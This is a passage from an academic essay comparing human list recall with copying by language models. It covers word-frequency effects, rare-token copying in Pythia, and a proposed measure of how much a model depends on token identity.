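People also copy unevenly. When they repeat a short list of words in order, they recall common words better than rare ones, and real words better than made-up ones. Hulme, Roodenrys and colleagues (1997), in *Word-Frequency Effects on Short-Term Memory Tasks*, attributed the frequency effect to retrieval. On their account, the memory of every word fades in the same way, and people use their long-term knowledge of how words sound to restore what is left, which is easier for common words.

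Like the argument from location, this account has one storage process for all words and an uneven final step. But it has trouble explaining a result from *High- and Low-Frequency Words Are Recalled Equally Well in Alternating Lists* (2003). When Hulme, Stuart and colleagues mixed common and rare words in the same list, the difference in recall disappeared. If people repaired each word separately at retrieval, common words should have kept their advantage. The researchers suggested that recall also depends on associations between the words in a list, which are stronger among common words.

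The same experiment would be informative for language models, because the test of rare tokens in the Pythia models used only unmixed sequences. If the models copied rare tokens as easily as common ones in mixed sequences, the weakness would come from the sequence as a whole and not from the individual tokens.

A defender of the copying rule might argue from the human evidence that uneven success is compatible with following a rule that is indifferent to content. People can follow the instruction to repeat a list, whatever words it contains, but they succeed more often with some words than with others.

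The argument depends on its first premise, which some psychologists would reject. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-Term Memory for Serial Order*, modelled list recall with a recurrent neural network that has no explicit rule or variables. If human recall works like that, then by the same parallel neither people nor language models count as following a symbolic rule. The parallel therefore works only against a critic who thinks that people follow such rules and that uneven copying proves that models don't.

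Similar results in people and models can also have different causes. A person's memory of a word fades, but a transformer's record of an earlier token stays available and unchanged as long as the token remains in the context. A model's difficulty with rare tokens therefore can't come from having to repair a faded memory.

### Whether indifference comes in degrees

In all these arguments, copying is either indifferent to content or not. On a graded view, it can be more or less indifferent to content. Under Shea's distinction, a single step is either content-specific or not, but Shea emphasises that a system can combine both kinds of step. The transformer trained by Wu and colleagues was also a combination, though its shortcut depended on position instead of content.

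Huang and colleagues also built models between the extremes by giving random vectors to some of the tokens in each text and letting the others keep their learned ones. With 20% of tokens randomised, the model was 25% more likely to improve on a standard model than to do worse across a collection of language tasks, particularly those that involve retrieving information from the context. Researchers can vary the proportion of randomised tokens continuously, so in at least one sense models can be trained to be more or less indifferent to content.

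The definition of lexinvariance suggests a way to measure how much an ordinary model depends on token identity. A researcher could take a repeated random sequence, replace its tokens with others, and compare the log probabilities the model gives to the second copy in each version. The average size of the difference over many replacements would be zero for a model that ignored token identity and large for one that depended on it heavily.

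Such a score would be useful for comparing models, but it wouldn't show where in a model the unevenness arises. One model might copy unevenly because some tokens have poor vectors, and another because it uses separate heads for different parts of the vocabulary. The two could have identical scores, although only the first uses a single operation for all tokens.

The score would also depend on how it weights the tokens. Suppose a model can't copy a tenth of its vocabulary, and those tokens make up one thousandth of ordinary text. It can then copy 99.9% of the tokens in that text, but only 90% of its vocabulary. The first figure is what matters to someone using the model, but a claim about copying "regardless of what A and B are" weights rare and common tokens equally.
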